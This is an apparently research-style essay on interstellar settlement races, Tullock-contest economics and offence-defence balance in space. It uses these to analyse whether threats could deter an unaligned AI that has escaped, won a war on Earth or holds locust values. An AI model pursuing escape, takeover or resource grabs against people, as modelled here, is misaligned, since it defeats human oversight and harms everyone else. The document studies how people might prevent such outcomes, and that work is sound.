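Hanson's later *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* suggests that settlers who fall far behind the front would do better to stop chasing it, since they have almost no chance of returning to it. If a departing wave leaves even a few resources at an oasis, the colonists who remain can develop it. Colonists need not remain at every oasis, because a few well-developed ones can send out seeds to resettle their neighbours. Competition at the front discourages leaving colonists behind, but only weakly, because doing so takes so few resources. The regions behind the front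 would then be full of activity, and each would belong mainly to the descendants of the settlers who left people there as the front passed.

An AI that wants lasting resources could join the race for unclaimed stars and galaxies at full speed, leave a small colony at every stop, and lose only what it burned on the way. Hanson offered the assumptions behind his essay tentatively, giving them at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

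The essay also has implications for when anyone could make a threat. While growth near Earth is fast, a later and richer expedition can overrun settlers who left early. Once growth slows and the front of settlement is moving away at nearly the highest possible speed, nobody behind it can catch, punish or reward the settlers there. People would therefore have to agree on the terms of a race, or agree to call one off, before the fastest probes leave. After that, only threats already built into the probes' instructions would matter.

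### What extra speed costs

How much racers would burn depends partly on how much energy they can usefully put into speed. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²) for a probe moving at speed v. Converting the whole probe into energy would yield mc², so launching it takes γ − 1 times the energy in its own mass. The table's last column ignores the expansion of space.

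| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Kinetic energy as a multiple of rest energy | Launch mass per kilogram delivered, with a perfect braking rocket | Time to cross a billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 4.4 kg | 1,111 million years |
| 0.99 | 6.09 | 14 kg | 1,010 million years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 45 kg | 1,001 million years |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 141 kg | 1,000.1 million years |

Raising a probe's speed from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves about 9 million years on a journey of a billion light years. Going to 0.9999 more than triples the energy again and saves less than another million years. At 0.999 of light speed, the probe arrives only about a million years after light would, so a rival that left at the same time couldn't beat it by more than that. A million years hardly matters without a rival, but in a race it could determine who owns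 a galaxy.

The need to slow down further increases the energy required for higher speeds. Launchers at home can accelerate a probe, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated the minimum mass this could require, assuming an ideal rocket that turns all its fuel into light. A probe travelling at 87% of light speed must set out with 3.7 times the mass it will deliver, and one travelling at 99.5% must set out with 19.9 times. Once the braking fuel is included, launching a probe at 99.9% of light speed takes about 11 times as much energy as launching one at 99% for the same delivered mass.

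Realistic engines are much worse. The plan to dismantle Mercury comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which also calculates how heavy a probe would have to be at launch to bring 30 grams of machinery to a halt in another galaxy.

| Speed before braking | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
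| 80% of light speed | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

The fastest of these voyages needs a probe of a few kilograms if it uses antimatter, but is infeasible with fission, so a racer may gain most from developing a better engine. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention magnetic sails, which would push against the destination galaxy's magnetic field and could save most of the fuel, but they left sails out to keep the estimate conservative.

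Dust also limits a probe's speed. Sandberg assumes that a grain destroys a probe if the impact carries enough energy to break every chemical bond in it, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. He considers a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram a plausible hazard. By that rule, a bare 30-gram probe could survive hitting such a grain at up to about 13% of light speed, a 5-kilogram probe at up to about 91%, and a one-tonne probe at more than 99.999%. A heavy load of braking fuel therefore also helps a probe survive dust. For heavy probes, Sandberg found that the need to brake usually limits speed long before dust does.

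The danger from dust depends a good deal on the route. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sandberg said that dust between galaxies seems to be thin, but that a fast craft would probably hit some in certain directions through the plane of the Milky Way. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the expected number of fatal hits, as it does for rockets flying through debris around the Earth, but here the sender can choose a path with less dust.

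The thin gas between the stars also limits a probe's speed. At 87% of light speed, it would deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A probe shaped like a one-metre cube would reach 1,800 kelvin, roughly the melting point of iron, at about 99.7% of light speed. A long thin rod could go somewhat faster, up to about 99.995%. These are rough limits for ordinary materials, and Sandberg notes that some would not apply if a civilisation could build with something tougher.

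Racers probably face a speed limit. Getting a probe through takes modest resources at speeds below the limit, but the requirement rises so steeply near it that even a racer with vast resources could go barely any faster. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is, because it depends on engines and shields that do not exist.

### How little a launch programme needs

Armstrong and Sandberg's main result in "Eternity in Six Hours" is that starting to settle the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. In their plan, probes travel directly from the solar system to the other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator that lands on a planet or asteroid, builds industry there, and launches more probes to nearby stars.

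This estimate depends heavily on the 30-gram replicator, which no one can build or has designed in detail. Armstrong and Sandberg reasoned from nature, where the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and build oak trees. They also reasoned that data storage seems to be no obstacle, since a gram of diamond could in principle hold all the world's data. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a conservative 1980 design by Robert Freitas. If every probe were heavier in the same proportion, the energy needed would rise from six hours of sunlight to about 11,000 years of it, which is still only about a millionth of what the Sun emits in its lifetime.

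Sandberg's later calculation suggests the same for much larger cargoes. A civilisation that could turn mass freely into energy could use the matter in one solar system to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars at about 96% of light speed. Gathering more fuel before leaving also takes few resources compared with what it gains. To raise γ from 2 to 100 million, far beyond any speed that dust and gas would probably allow, a civilisation would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide. If the slower launch used up a whole solar system, the faster one would need about 100 million of them, less than a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way.

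*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts the finding that settling other galaxies with self-copying probes is feasible and takes little energy, and treats what the probes do after they arrive as the more open question. The argument for feasibility rests on known physics and assumed engineering. The weakest assumptions are about the engines and the replicator, but neither seems likely to be wrong by enough that launching probes would take a large share of a galaxy's resources.

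### How much a race would burn

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* predicts that settlers burn whatever resources they can use quickly. This could be less than a millionth of the total. Neither the paper nor his later essay estimates the fraction, so despite the paper's title, Hanson did not show that most of the resources would go to waste.

If settlers raced across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, at half the speed of light, the race would last 200,000 years. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so even if the settlers used all the starlight emitted during the race, they would use only one part in 50,000 of such a star's light. Starlight carries off less than 0.1% of a star's mass, so they would use less than one part in 50 million of the energy in the star's matter. A race like Hanson's wildfire could therefore cross the entire galaxy and leave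 nearly all its energy for whoever settled there afterwards.

To do much worse than this, racers would need a fast way to consume whole stars, perhaps by feeding matter to small black holes. They would also need a reason to do it, and going faster doesn't seem to be one. Each further gain in speed is smaller and takes much more energy, faster probes need more shielding, and a racer that stays at a star long enough to take it apart loses time to rivals that don't.

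A second reason for doubt is that settlement may take very few hops. Hanson's selection works over many generations, each launching the next across a short distance. In his later essay he assumed that no seed could reliably travel a million light years in one voyage. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that probes can cross directly to other galaxies, they could also reach every star in the Milky Way in one or two hops. That would give selection very little time to replace the original settlers with faster ones.

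Selection might have more opportunity to act between galaxies than within one, because probes on longer voyages can extend their range by stopping to refuel. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, and a probe that refuels can speed up again. Sandberg reports that at half the speed of light, one launch can eventually reach about 4 billion light years, while a probe that stops every billion years can reach 7.5 billion. At 80% of light speed the gain is only 60%, and the fastest probes gain little by stopping. Even between galaxies, stops a billion years apart would allow far fewer generations than Hanson had in mind.

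One commenter used to think Hanson was probably right, but after spending some time on these points, he now gives only about a 30% chance that an uncoordinated race for the galaxy would waste most of its resources. He still considers severe waste plausible and worth investigating, and thinks there are no strong arguments either way. He leaves open the possibility that racers might use their resources to send more ships instead of faster ones, which the energy needed for a single probe doesn't rule out.

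Sandberg's calculations don't support the idea that settling space quickly must waste a lot of resources, but he doesn't call a race harmless. Settlers far apart can't enforce rules on one another, so if they part with bad rules, or none, they could waste a great deal later. He points to earlier work suggesting that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times more if settlers save them for the very distant future than if they use them early, so even an incentive to use them too soon could be disastrous. This danger comes from distrust among settlers after the race and has little to do with how fast they travelled.

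This changes what a threat to race could achieve. Let b be the fraction of resources that the race burns, and h the fraction of the remainder that people reach first. The AI keeps (1 − b)(1 − h) of what it would otherwise have won, so the threatened loss d is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − h). In the earlier example, a threat certain to take effect had to remove more than 83% of the AI's winnings to deter it. If the race burned a millionth of the resources, people would have to reach more than 83% of the rest first. If it burned 70%, they would need to reach 45% of the rest. If it burned 90%, the AI would be deterred even if people won nothing.

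A very wasteful race would give a weak rival a lot of power if it could make the AI join in. But people would also lose most of what they were racing for, so the AI might doubt that they would start. If races waste little, which seems more likely, people would have good reason to start one whether or not the AI attacked. For the threat to work, they would have to show that they were leaving some reachable galaxies unclaimed and would race for them if the AI attacked.

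### When one side has more resources

Two sides racing for unclaimed stars and galaxies won't necessarily divide them in proportion to their resources. Sandberg considered two groups that start at the same time and place, have equally good technology, and can see what the other is doing. The group with more resources wins everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival, using its remaining resources to make them faster, and arriving first at every destination.

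A small advantage in resources is enough to reach distant galaxies first. Suppose one side has 51% of the resources and the other 49%, and the weaker side puts half of its share into probes and half into energy. Its probes then reach a γ of 2, or 86.6% of light speed. The stronger side can build the same mass of probes and put slightly more into energy, so its probes reach 87.7%. Ignoring braking and the expansion of space, they would reach a galaxy a billion light years away more than 14 million years earlier.

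The weaker side could improve its chances in a few ways. It could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets, although a rival who noticed could do the same. It could launch in secret. It could also take advantage of the speed limit set by dust, because once both sides' probes reach that limit, extra energy no longer helps and some of the arrivals depend on luck. Sandberg expects the weaker side to then send risky probes in the hope that some get there first. He also assumes that nobody takes a place from whoever settled it first, so his result doesn't cover any war that follows the race.

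The stronger side can also lose by being careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once towards a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years to go directly, so it settles nearby stars, gathers resources there, and then makes a dash that arrives after 214 years. The rival wins only if it gathers for between seven and forty years. The first group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

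Whether the threat deters an unaligned AI depends on who would have more resources when the race began. After the unaligned AI had won a war on Earth, the surviving aligned AIs would probably have far fewer resources than it. By Sandberg's reasoning, they would lose nearly every galaxy they raced for, so d would be close to zero.

An early start would give people only a limited advantage, because faster AI probes could overtake their ships. A probe that leaves D years later but travels faster overtakes at a distance of D/(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) light years, where v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds as fractions of light speed. If people's last fleet left at 0.9 of light speed and the AI's probes followed a thousand years later at 0.99, the AI would be ahead beyond about 9,900 light years, well inside the Milky Way. If the speeds were 0.99 and 0.999, it would be ahead beyond about 110,000 light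 years. Only a fleet already travelling at the speed limit would keep its lead. By the time the AI set out, some of the galaxies that such a fleet would go on to settle near the edge of the reachable universe would be permanently beyond the AI's reach.

A threat to race an AI for stars and galaxies after losing a war to it is weak unless the fleet is very fast and has left, or can certainly leave, before the defeat. People could launch such a fleet in advance with orders to leave some galaxies alone unless it hears of an attack. But the news would travel at the speed of light and take a very long time to catch a fleet moving almost as fast. A fleet that had been travelling at 0.99 of light speed for ten years would receive the message about 990 years after it was sent. That delay would matter little to a patient AI, so the threat might still work if the AI couldn't block or forge the message.

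Racing looks much better as a way to limit what an AI could gain by escaping after it had lost. People would then control most of the industry in the solar system, and they could overtake the escaped probe even if they never intercepted it. If it left at half the speed of light and people launched probes a century later at 90% of the speed of light, they would overtake it about 112 light years away. If the AI probe's descendants spread at the same speed in every direction, they would reach about 24,000 stars, a negligible part of the reachable universe, before people were ahead of them everywhere.

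The probe would not have to stay slow. At the first star it reached, it could gather the resources for a faster launch, as the weaker group does in Sandberg's example. People would need to use their larger industry quickly, both to claim the surrounding stars and to send their own probes further out. If they did, the share an AI could expect to gain by escaping after a defeat might fall to almost nothing.

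### Rivals with locust values

Hanson's race favours settlers who care only about staying at the front of the expansion. An unaligned AI might have such values from the beginning, which would plausibly make it faster than any rival that wanted to use the resources for something else.

A locust may have almost no advantage over an AI that wants to build something with the stars, because that AI can do exactly what a locust does until the last reachable galaxies are taken, and only then start building. A probe has to carry a vast library of designs, maps and software anyway, so the instructions for what to do afterwards add very little to its mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of 10 billion light years. The uneven spacing of the stars would make far more difference.

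The expansion of space stops the race long before this tiny difference can decide it. In an endless universe that didn't expand, the faster settlers would eventually spread around the slower ones and enclose them. Expansion also reduces the temptation to burn resources near the end, since speeding up is pointless once there is nowhere left to go. Machines can keep several copies of their instructions and correct errors by comparing them, so their descendants need not drift towards locust values as living things might.

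This strategy takes considerable foresight. Someone has to give the probes goals that will survive billions of years of copying, and the probes must be willing to postpone nearly everything they value until the race ends. A designer in a hurry to launch might leave those goals out. The strategy would also require more than a few extra instructions if each probe had to leave behind enough equipment to hold the places it settled.

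Philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure that the difference would be small. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, he imagined locusts burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy would lose far more than they gained, but burning it is part of what the locusts want. Over a billion light years, a 1% difference in speed saves around 10 million years, and by Sandberg's reasoning the locusts would always arrive first. Carlsmith said the outcome depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he is not an expert.

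His example looks physically unlikely. Going 1% faster than 0.9 of light speed takes about 8% more launch energy for the same probe, which any serious competitor could supply. Going 1% faster than 0.99 takes about 11 times as much, still far less than the energy in a galaxy. Above roughly that speed, a 1% increase is impossible because the probe would exceed the speed of light. For locusts to gain an edge that others would refuse to match, the extra speed would have to be attainable but use up a large share of a galaxy. That could perhaps happen close to the dust limit, where racers might need enormous numbers of spare probes. Locusts might also gain such an edge if burning resources helped in some way other than speed.

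Carlsmith's other point holds even if the locusts have no speed advantage. Two rivals that both want to use the galaxies have a reason to agree to slow down, since they would prefer not to waste them. Locusts don't mind waste, so they lack that reason and would not be deterred by the large values of b that made a race so frightening to other AIs.

A locust would still lose something real if others reached the places ahead of it first, and this leaves more room for a bargain than Carlsmith's remark might suggest. An AI that simply wants to consume as much as possible would rather have a tenth of the galaxies than none. If people were strong enough to win the race, they could offer it that tenth in return for peace, although they might find it hard to accept what it did with those galaxies. An AI that cared only about being at the front would have no use for a tenth, or for any region with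 a border.

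## Two sides contesting one galaxy

Even if racers gain almost nothing from extra speed, they might still waste resources by sending more ships. Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2026, in an online exchange with other AI safety researchers, and used a small model of two sides competing for a single galaxy to show how much they might waste.

### Dai's two-galaxy model

Two players each own half of one galaxy, and a second galaxy of the same size is empty. Each player can use up part of what it owns as effort, for example by turning it into ships. It then wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. If player A spends x and player B spends y, A ends with

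(0.5 − x) + x/(x + y).

The first part is what A keeps and the second is what A wins. As A spends more effort, its winnings rise at a rate of y/(x + y)², while what it keeps falls at a rate of 1. A should therefore keep spending until y/(x + y)² falls to 1. B faces the same choice, so both spend the same amount in equilibrium, where neither would do better by changing its own spending. Setting y equal to x gives x/(4x²) = 1, so x is 0.25.

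Each player burns half of what it owns, wins half of the second galaxy, and ends with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a contest, each would have ended with 1. The contest destroys a quarter of all the resources, and neither player can do better by holding back alone. If A burned nothing while B burned 0.25, B would take the whole second galaxy and A would be left with 0.5.

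### When one side is much larger

Dai solved the model only for equal holdings. The same formula covers unequal holdings, but the calculations for those cases are not his. If a rival spends y, a player's best response is to spend √y − y, or everything it has if it has less than that.

Suppose people hold 0.99 of the first galaxy and an unaligned AI holds 0.01. The AI would like to spend far more than it has, so it spends everything. People's best reply is to spend √0.01 − 0.01, or 0.09. The AI's spending is then a tenth of the total, so it wins a tenth of the second galaxy and ends with 0.10. People end with 1.80. If the two sides had divided the second galaxy in proportion to their holdings, the AI would have had 0.02 and people 1.98.

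| AI's share of the first galaxy | AI spends | People spend | AI ends with (proportional split) | People end with (proportional split) | Share of all resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 (0.02) | 1.80 (1.98) | 5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 (0.20) | 1.37 (1.80) | 16% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 (0.50) | 1.00 (1.50) | 25% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.85 (1.20) | 25% |
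| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 (1.00) | 0.75 (1.00) | 25% |

The smaller side gains because the larger side has little reason to increase its effort. If people raised their effort from 0.09 to 0.10, their share of the second galaxy would rise only from 90% to 90.9%, which is worth less than the extra effort. The AI's last bit of effort, by contrast, gains it nine times the value of that effort. Economists call this kind of result the paradox of power and have found support for it in laboratory experiments.

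So an AI that holds less than a quarter of the resources would prefer this contest to a proportional split, and a threat to contest would not deter it. People could make the contest unattractive by promising to spend much more. To limit an AI with 1% of the resources to the 0.02 it would get from a proportional split, they would have to spend 0.49. That would leave them with 1.48, while spending only 0.09 would leave them with 1.80. They would be tempted to spend the smaller amount once the contest began, and the AI could foresee this.

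In this model the total is not fixed, so copying the AI's strategy can preserve people's 99% share, as the theorem predicts, while greatly shrinking the total. Suppose people divide into 99 groups, as in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, and each group owns 0.01 of the first galaxy, like the AI. If all 100 players compete separately for the second galaxy, each spends 0.0099 and ends with 0.0101. People end up with 99% of what remains, but the contest has used up nearly half of the two galaxies, so they have only 1.00 between them. They would have had 1.80 if they had acted together and held back.

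The same arithmetic would help people if they were the smaller side. Suppose the AI has won a war on Earth and holds 0.90 of the first galaxy, while surviving aligned AIs hold 0.10. The AI would end with about 1.90 if it could take the second galaxy uncontested, with almost no resources, but with 1.37 if the survivors contested it, so the threatened loss d is about 0.28. If the survivors held only 0.01, d would be about 0.10. The threat is easy to believe because survivors with 0.10 would end with 0.32 if they fought and only 0.10 if they didn't. But a d of 0.28 is much smaller than the 0.83 needed in the earlier example, and it depends on the survivors winning galaxies in proportion to their effort.

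### Where the formula comes from

Dai's rule is standard in economics. *Rent seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) traces the subject to Gordon Tullock's 1967 observation that society loses when people compete for a privileged benefit, such as a monopoly. Lobbying for a monopoly uses up time and money without making it more valuable.

*Tullock conflict with violence and asymmetric cost structures* gives the usual formula for a player's chance of winning. The player's effort is raised to some power r, then divided by the sum of both players' efforts, each raised to r. When r is 1, as in Dai's model, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket. A higher r gives a larger advantage to the player who puts in more effort. Two players with half a galaxy each would put in r/4 of a galaxy apiece, so at r = 2 they would use up everything they had.

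Under this formula, if one side commits no resources, the other can win the entire prize with a single ship, so mutual restraint is never stable. In other contests economists have studied, success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, and one side may give in without committing any resources, or both may stay at peace.

Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) compare contests with bargaining, in which the players' shares can add up to the whole prize. In a contest the shares add up to less, because effort uses up the rest. For a class of contests that treat the two players differently, they found that any pair of shares adding up to less than the whole prize is possible. So we can't predict much from the theory alone about how two sides would divide a galaxy, because almost any outcome follows from some contest rule.

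The next table shows how much the rule matters when people hold 0.99 and the AI holds 0.01.

| What decides the second galaxy | AI ends with | People end with | Resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful division in proportion to holdings | 0.02 | 1.98 | none |
| Share of effort (r = 1) | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Share of effort squared (r = 2) | 0.03 | 1.90 | 0.07 |
| Share of effort cubed (r = 3) | 0.014 | 1.93 | 0.05 |
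| Larger effort wins outright | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Share of effort, but effort beyond a millionth of a galaxy is useless | 0.51 | 1.49 | almost none |

If the larger effort wins outright, people can commit slightly more resources than the AI owns and be certain to win. The AI would then get nothing from the second galaxy, so it would prefer a proportional split, and the threat to contest works. The threat also works for any r above roughly 2.5. If the two sides are equal, though, the same rule leads each to keep trying to commit more than the other. On average, they together use up as much as the second galaxy is worth, and each ends with the 0.5 it started with.

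In the last row, which is the most uncomfortable for people, a tiny effort achieves everything that effort can achieve. The contest then wastes almost nothing, but the AI can make that effort as easily as people can, so it takes half of the second galaxy although it started with 1% of the first.

A head start need not discourage the side that is behind. *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests* (Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak) studies contests between a leader and an underdog in which each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The underdog put in more effort than the leader, both when effort added to the prize and when it destroyed part of it. If people sent a fleet ahead, an AI might therefore respond by putting more effort into the race.

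### Which physical facts decide the rule

In Sandberg's result, the richer side reaches everything first, so the larger effort wins outright. This holds when extra energy still increases speed and the first side to arrive keeps the whole galaxy. Whether it could keep the galaxy depends on whether its rival lands before the first settlers have spread across it, which would take about 200,000 years at half the speed of light in a galaxy like the Milky Way.

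A probe travelling a billion light years at 0.999 of light speed would arrive millions of years before one travelling at 0.99, which is plenty of time to fill the destination galaxy. Over the roughly 2.5 million light years to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, the lead would be only about 23,000 years. If the probes landed on opposite sides of Andromeda and their descendants spread at the same speed, the first probe's descendants would hold only a little over half of the galaxy when the two groups met. A slightly faster side could therefore take all of a distant galaxy but have to share the nearest ones almost evenly.

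Dai's formula becomes more plausible once both sides reach the speed limit. If every probe then travels equally fast apart from small random delays, each is equally likely to arrive first, so a side that sent 1% of the probes has a 1% chance of winning. Sandberg describes probes at the limit as lottery tickets, with odds set by the ratio of the two sides' resources. He thinks that using up large amounts of resources to send more probes makes sense only in this situation, or when so many probes fail on the way that only a huge fleet could get one through.

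It is doubtful that extra ships would keep helping for as long as Dai's equilibrium requires, because the amounts involved are so large. Each side in his model spends a quarter of a galaxy. For probes travelling at 96% of light speed, about 27% of that would go into the probes themselves and the rest into accelerating them. If the two galaxies had similar stars, each side would send about 70 Jupiter masses of probes towards every star like the Sun.

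A larger fleet would probably help least if both fleets arrived together and then competed to build industry. A side that landed a thousand times as many machines would be only ten doublings ahead. If industry doubled every year, that would be like arriving ten years earlier, a trivial lead compared with the time needed to cross a galaxy. The last row of the table roughly describes this case, with a small fleet doing almost as well as a vast one. If the fleets fought on arrival, however, size could matter a great deal, and the larger fleet might win more than its proportional share.

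Dai's assumption that the effort is entirely lost is fairly accurate for fast probes. With perfect launchers and an ideal braking rocket, a probe travelling at a fraction v of light speed delivers a fraction 1 − v of the mass spent on it. At 99% of light speed, only 1% of the resources arrive. At half of light speed, half would arrive, and the winner could still use them. A contest to send the most probes would therefore waste less than his model implies if the probes were slow.

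### The dispute between Dai and Greenblatt

Dai offered the model while disagreeing with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt had argued that if people came close to fully solving AI alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about the long-run future. Such people mainly want long-run resources, and the total is mostly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

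Dai replied that settlement looked more like Hanson's race to burn the commons. He also said that wars could destroy or degrade large parts of space. He argued that even if no war took place, the possibility of one would allow threats of mutual destruction that a more altruistic side could not copy.

Greenblatt thought serious waste was possible but unlikely. He expected the sides to negotiate over it particularly easily, because he thought few would have strong locust values. Dai answered that easy negotiation doesn't restore the unit-sum argument. In his button game, the players reach an outcome that wastes nothing, yet the more cautious one does worse because of what the other could do. Similarly, in the two-galaxy model, an AI with 1% of the first galaxy would refuse any peaceful division that left it with less than the 0.10 it could get by fighting, so the possibility of waste changes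 the division even if nobody wastes anything.

Greenblatt then said that even without negotiation the sides would burn only a small fraction of their resources, since a tiny fraction was enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. He added that he hadn't looked into this seriously and might be totally wrong. Dai first answered with a passage written by a language model, which said that racers would have to convert most of their resources into propulsion. He said this matched his own understanding. When another participant objected that the passage wasn't quantitative enough, Dai accepted that it was inconclusive. He suggested that a side could still gain by sending more colony ships, along with warships and escorts, and illustrated this with the two-galaxy model.

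Greenblatt's point that probes take few resources to build does not resolve this by itself, because only the ratio of the two efforts matters in Dai's formula. If each probe took a thousandth of the resources, each side would build a thousand times as many and still use up a quarter of a galaxy's worth of resources. Needing fewer resources per probe reduces the waste only if extra probes soon stop helping, which the physics makes likely but not certain.

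The size of the prize may matter more than the resources needed to build a ship. In Dai's model, the prize is only as large as everything the players already own, but a civilisation in one galaxy might be competing for billions of galaxies. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) analyses two players with different costs of effort who fight several Tullock contests at once. A simpler version, with equal costs and identical galaxies, works like Dai's model with one larger prize. If the prize is 100 galaxies or more, people with 0.99 of a galaxy and an AI with 0.01 both spend everything they have. The AI wins 1% of the prize, and the paradox of power disappears because people no longer have reason to hold back.

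With a prize of 20 billion galaxies, the two sides would burn their whole home galaxy but lose only one part in 20 billion of the total. They would split the rest 99 to 1. Dai's formula then gives something very close to a unit-sum game, which is Greenblatt's position. The AI would lose almost nothing in a contest compared with a proportional split, so a threat to contest the prize would not frighten it. It would also have nothing to gain from a contest.

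This depends on whether ships can reach all those galaxies directly from home, as Armstrong and Sandberg think they can. Dai asked what would happen if direct settlement became impractical beyond, say, ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies, and if settlers could quickly turn stars into usable energy with small black holes. New colonies would then keep finding tempting targets just within range, and would have large resources to use on them. Suppose two equal sides face a series of prizes, each as large as everything they currently hold, and never look beyond the next one. In each round, they lose a quarter of what they could have had. After ten rounds, they hold about 6% of what peaceful sharing would have given them. Players who looked further ahead would save more, but the range of a single launch could still make the difference between a contest that wastes almost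 nothing and one that wastes nearly everything.

Dai also argued that value might grow faster than resources. His example was using black holes to absorb entropy, the disorder that computers must get rid of as waste. A black hole's capacity for entropy grows with the square of its mass, so for someone who cares about this capacity, twice the mass could be worth four times as much. Two sides that split the matter equally would then each have only a quarter of the possible value. Dai thought that this point and his point about war might be stronger than his argument about ships.

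An AI with such values would be harder to satisfy with a small share. Getting 10% of the resources in peace would give it only 1% of the value of having everything, so without a threat it would attack if it had more than a 1% chance of winning everything. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would need more than a 10% chance. But the extra value comes from bringing matter together, and the expansion of space limits how much anyone can gather. Sandberg notes that only matter already bound by gravity, such as some superclusters of galaxies, will stay together. Beyond that scale, value would again grow in proportion to resources, so an AI that received a tenth of the superclusters whole would have about a tenth of the total value.

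## Attacking stars and galaxies already settled

Racing and contesting end once every galaxy has an owner, but a threat to attack the territory an AI has settled would not expire then. People could warn that they, or the aligned AIs that outlive them, will take the territory back or wreck it.

Whether attacking a settled star or galaxy could work depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how far a setting favours attackers or defenders. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* gives the examples of open ground, which helps attackers, and mountains, which help defenders. War in space would be defence-dominant if holding a star or galaxy took far fewer resources than capturing it.

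In a 2026 presentation, Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours explained AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations, one using all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of Andromeda. Both have invented everything useful that the known laws of physics allow. An attacker has its best chance against a neighbouring galaxy, but Millidge still concluded that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage. He is not a physicist, and the weapons in his analysis are extrapolations from known physics that nobody has built.

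### Lasers

An attacker could build lasers around many of its stars and aim them all at one place in another galaxy. Wiblin puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts, about a 400th of the Milky Way's starlight by Ord's figure. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in about a millisecond (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but that doesn't match his own figures). The target would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

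Beams spread as they travel, but they spread less if they come from a wider array. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, calls his neglect of this the essay's biggest mistake and says that the array would have to be at least 10¹⁴ metres wide. That looks far too large. By the critique's own formula, an array 2.3 million kilometres wide could focus visible light from Andromeda onto a circle the size of the Earth. Such an array would span about six times the distance to the Moon, much more than the roughly thousand kilometres Millidge had in mind, but it would be small compared with a Dyson swarm.

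Aiming is a more serious problem. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so an attacker there sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, the information used to aim the beam is five million years old. The attacker can still predict roughly where a star will be, which puts planets, Dyson swarms and anything built around the black hole at the galaxy's centre in danger, but it can't predict the position of a habitat that changes course at random.

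Suppose a habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second, about the speed of a racing car, just after the light the attacker sees has left it. By the time the beam arrives, the habitat could be 1.7 light years from where the attacker expected. If the attacker spread the full 10³⁵ watts over everywhere the habitat might be, the light would be about a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

Even planets are harder to hit than Wiblin suggests. If a star's measured speed is wrong by one millimetre per second, its predicted position five million years later will be off by slightly more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This would probably not save the planet, because a beam wide enough to cover the region of uncertainty could still deliver enough energy to blow up the Earth in about a week.

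### Relativistic projectiles

An attacker could also launch solid projectiles, without explosives, at a large fraction of the speed of light. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculated that one tonne travelling at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. As it approaches, a projectile can survey the galaxy, choose a target and steer to follow it, so random movement protects a habitat much less against projectiles than against lasers.

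The defender's main advantage is warning time. A projectile from Andromeda at 90% of light speed arrives almost 280,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99%, the gap is about 25,000 years. To cut it to one year, the projectile would have to travel within one part in 2.5 million of the speed of light, which is beyond the limits Sandberg calculated for ordinary materials flying through gas. A defender who missed the launch might still spot the projectile decades or centuries before impact, once it was inside the defender's galaxy.

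The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a small push will usually make it miss everything, as long as the defender also blinds its sensors or disables its engines so that it can't correct its course. Suppose a projectile is travelling towards a habitat at 90% of light speed and must be deflected by 100 kilometres to miss. By the time the defender sees it a light year away, it is about 40 days from impact, and a sideways push of three centimetres per second is enough. If the defender first sees it a light hour away, it is less than seven minutes from impact, and the push has to be about 250 metres per second. The defender's laser also takes time to reach the projectile, which leaves less time for the deflection and means the push would have to be larger.

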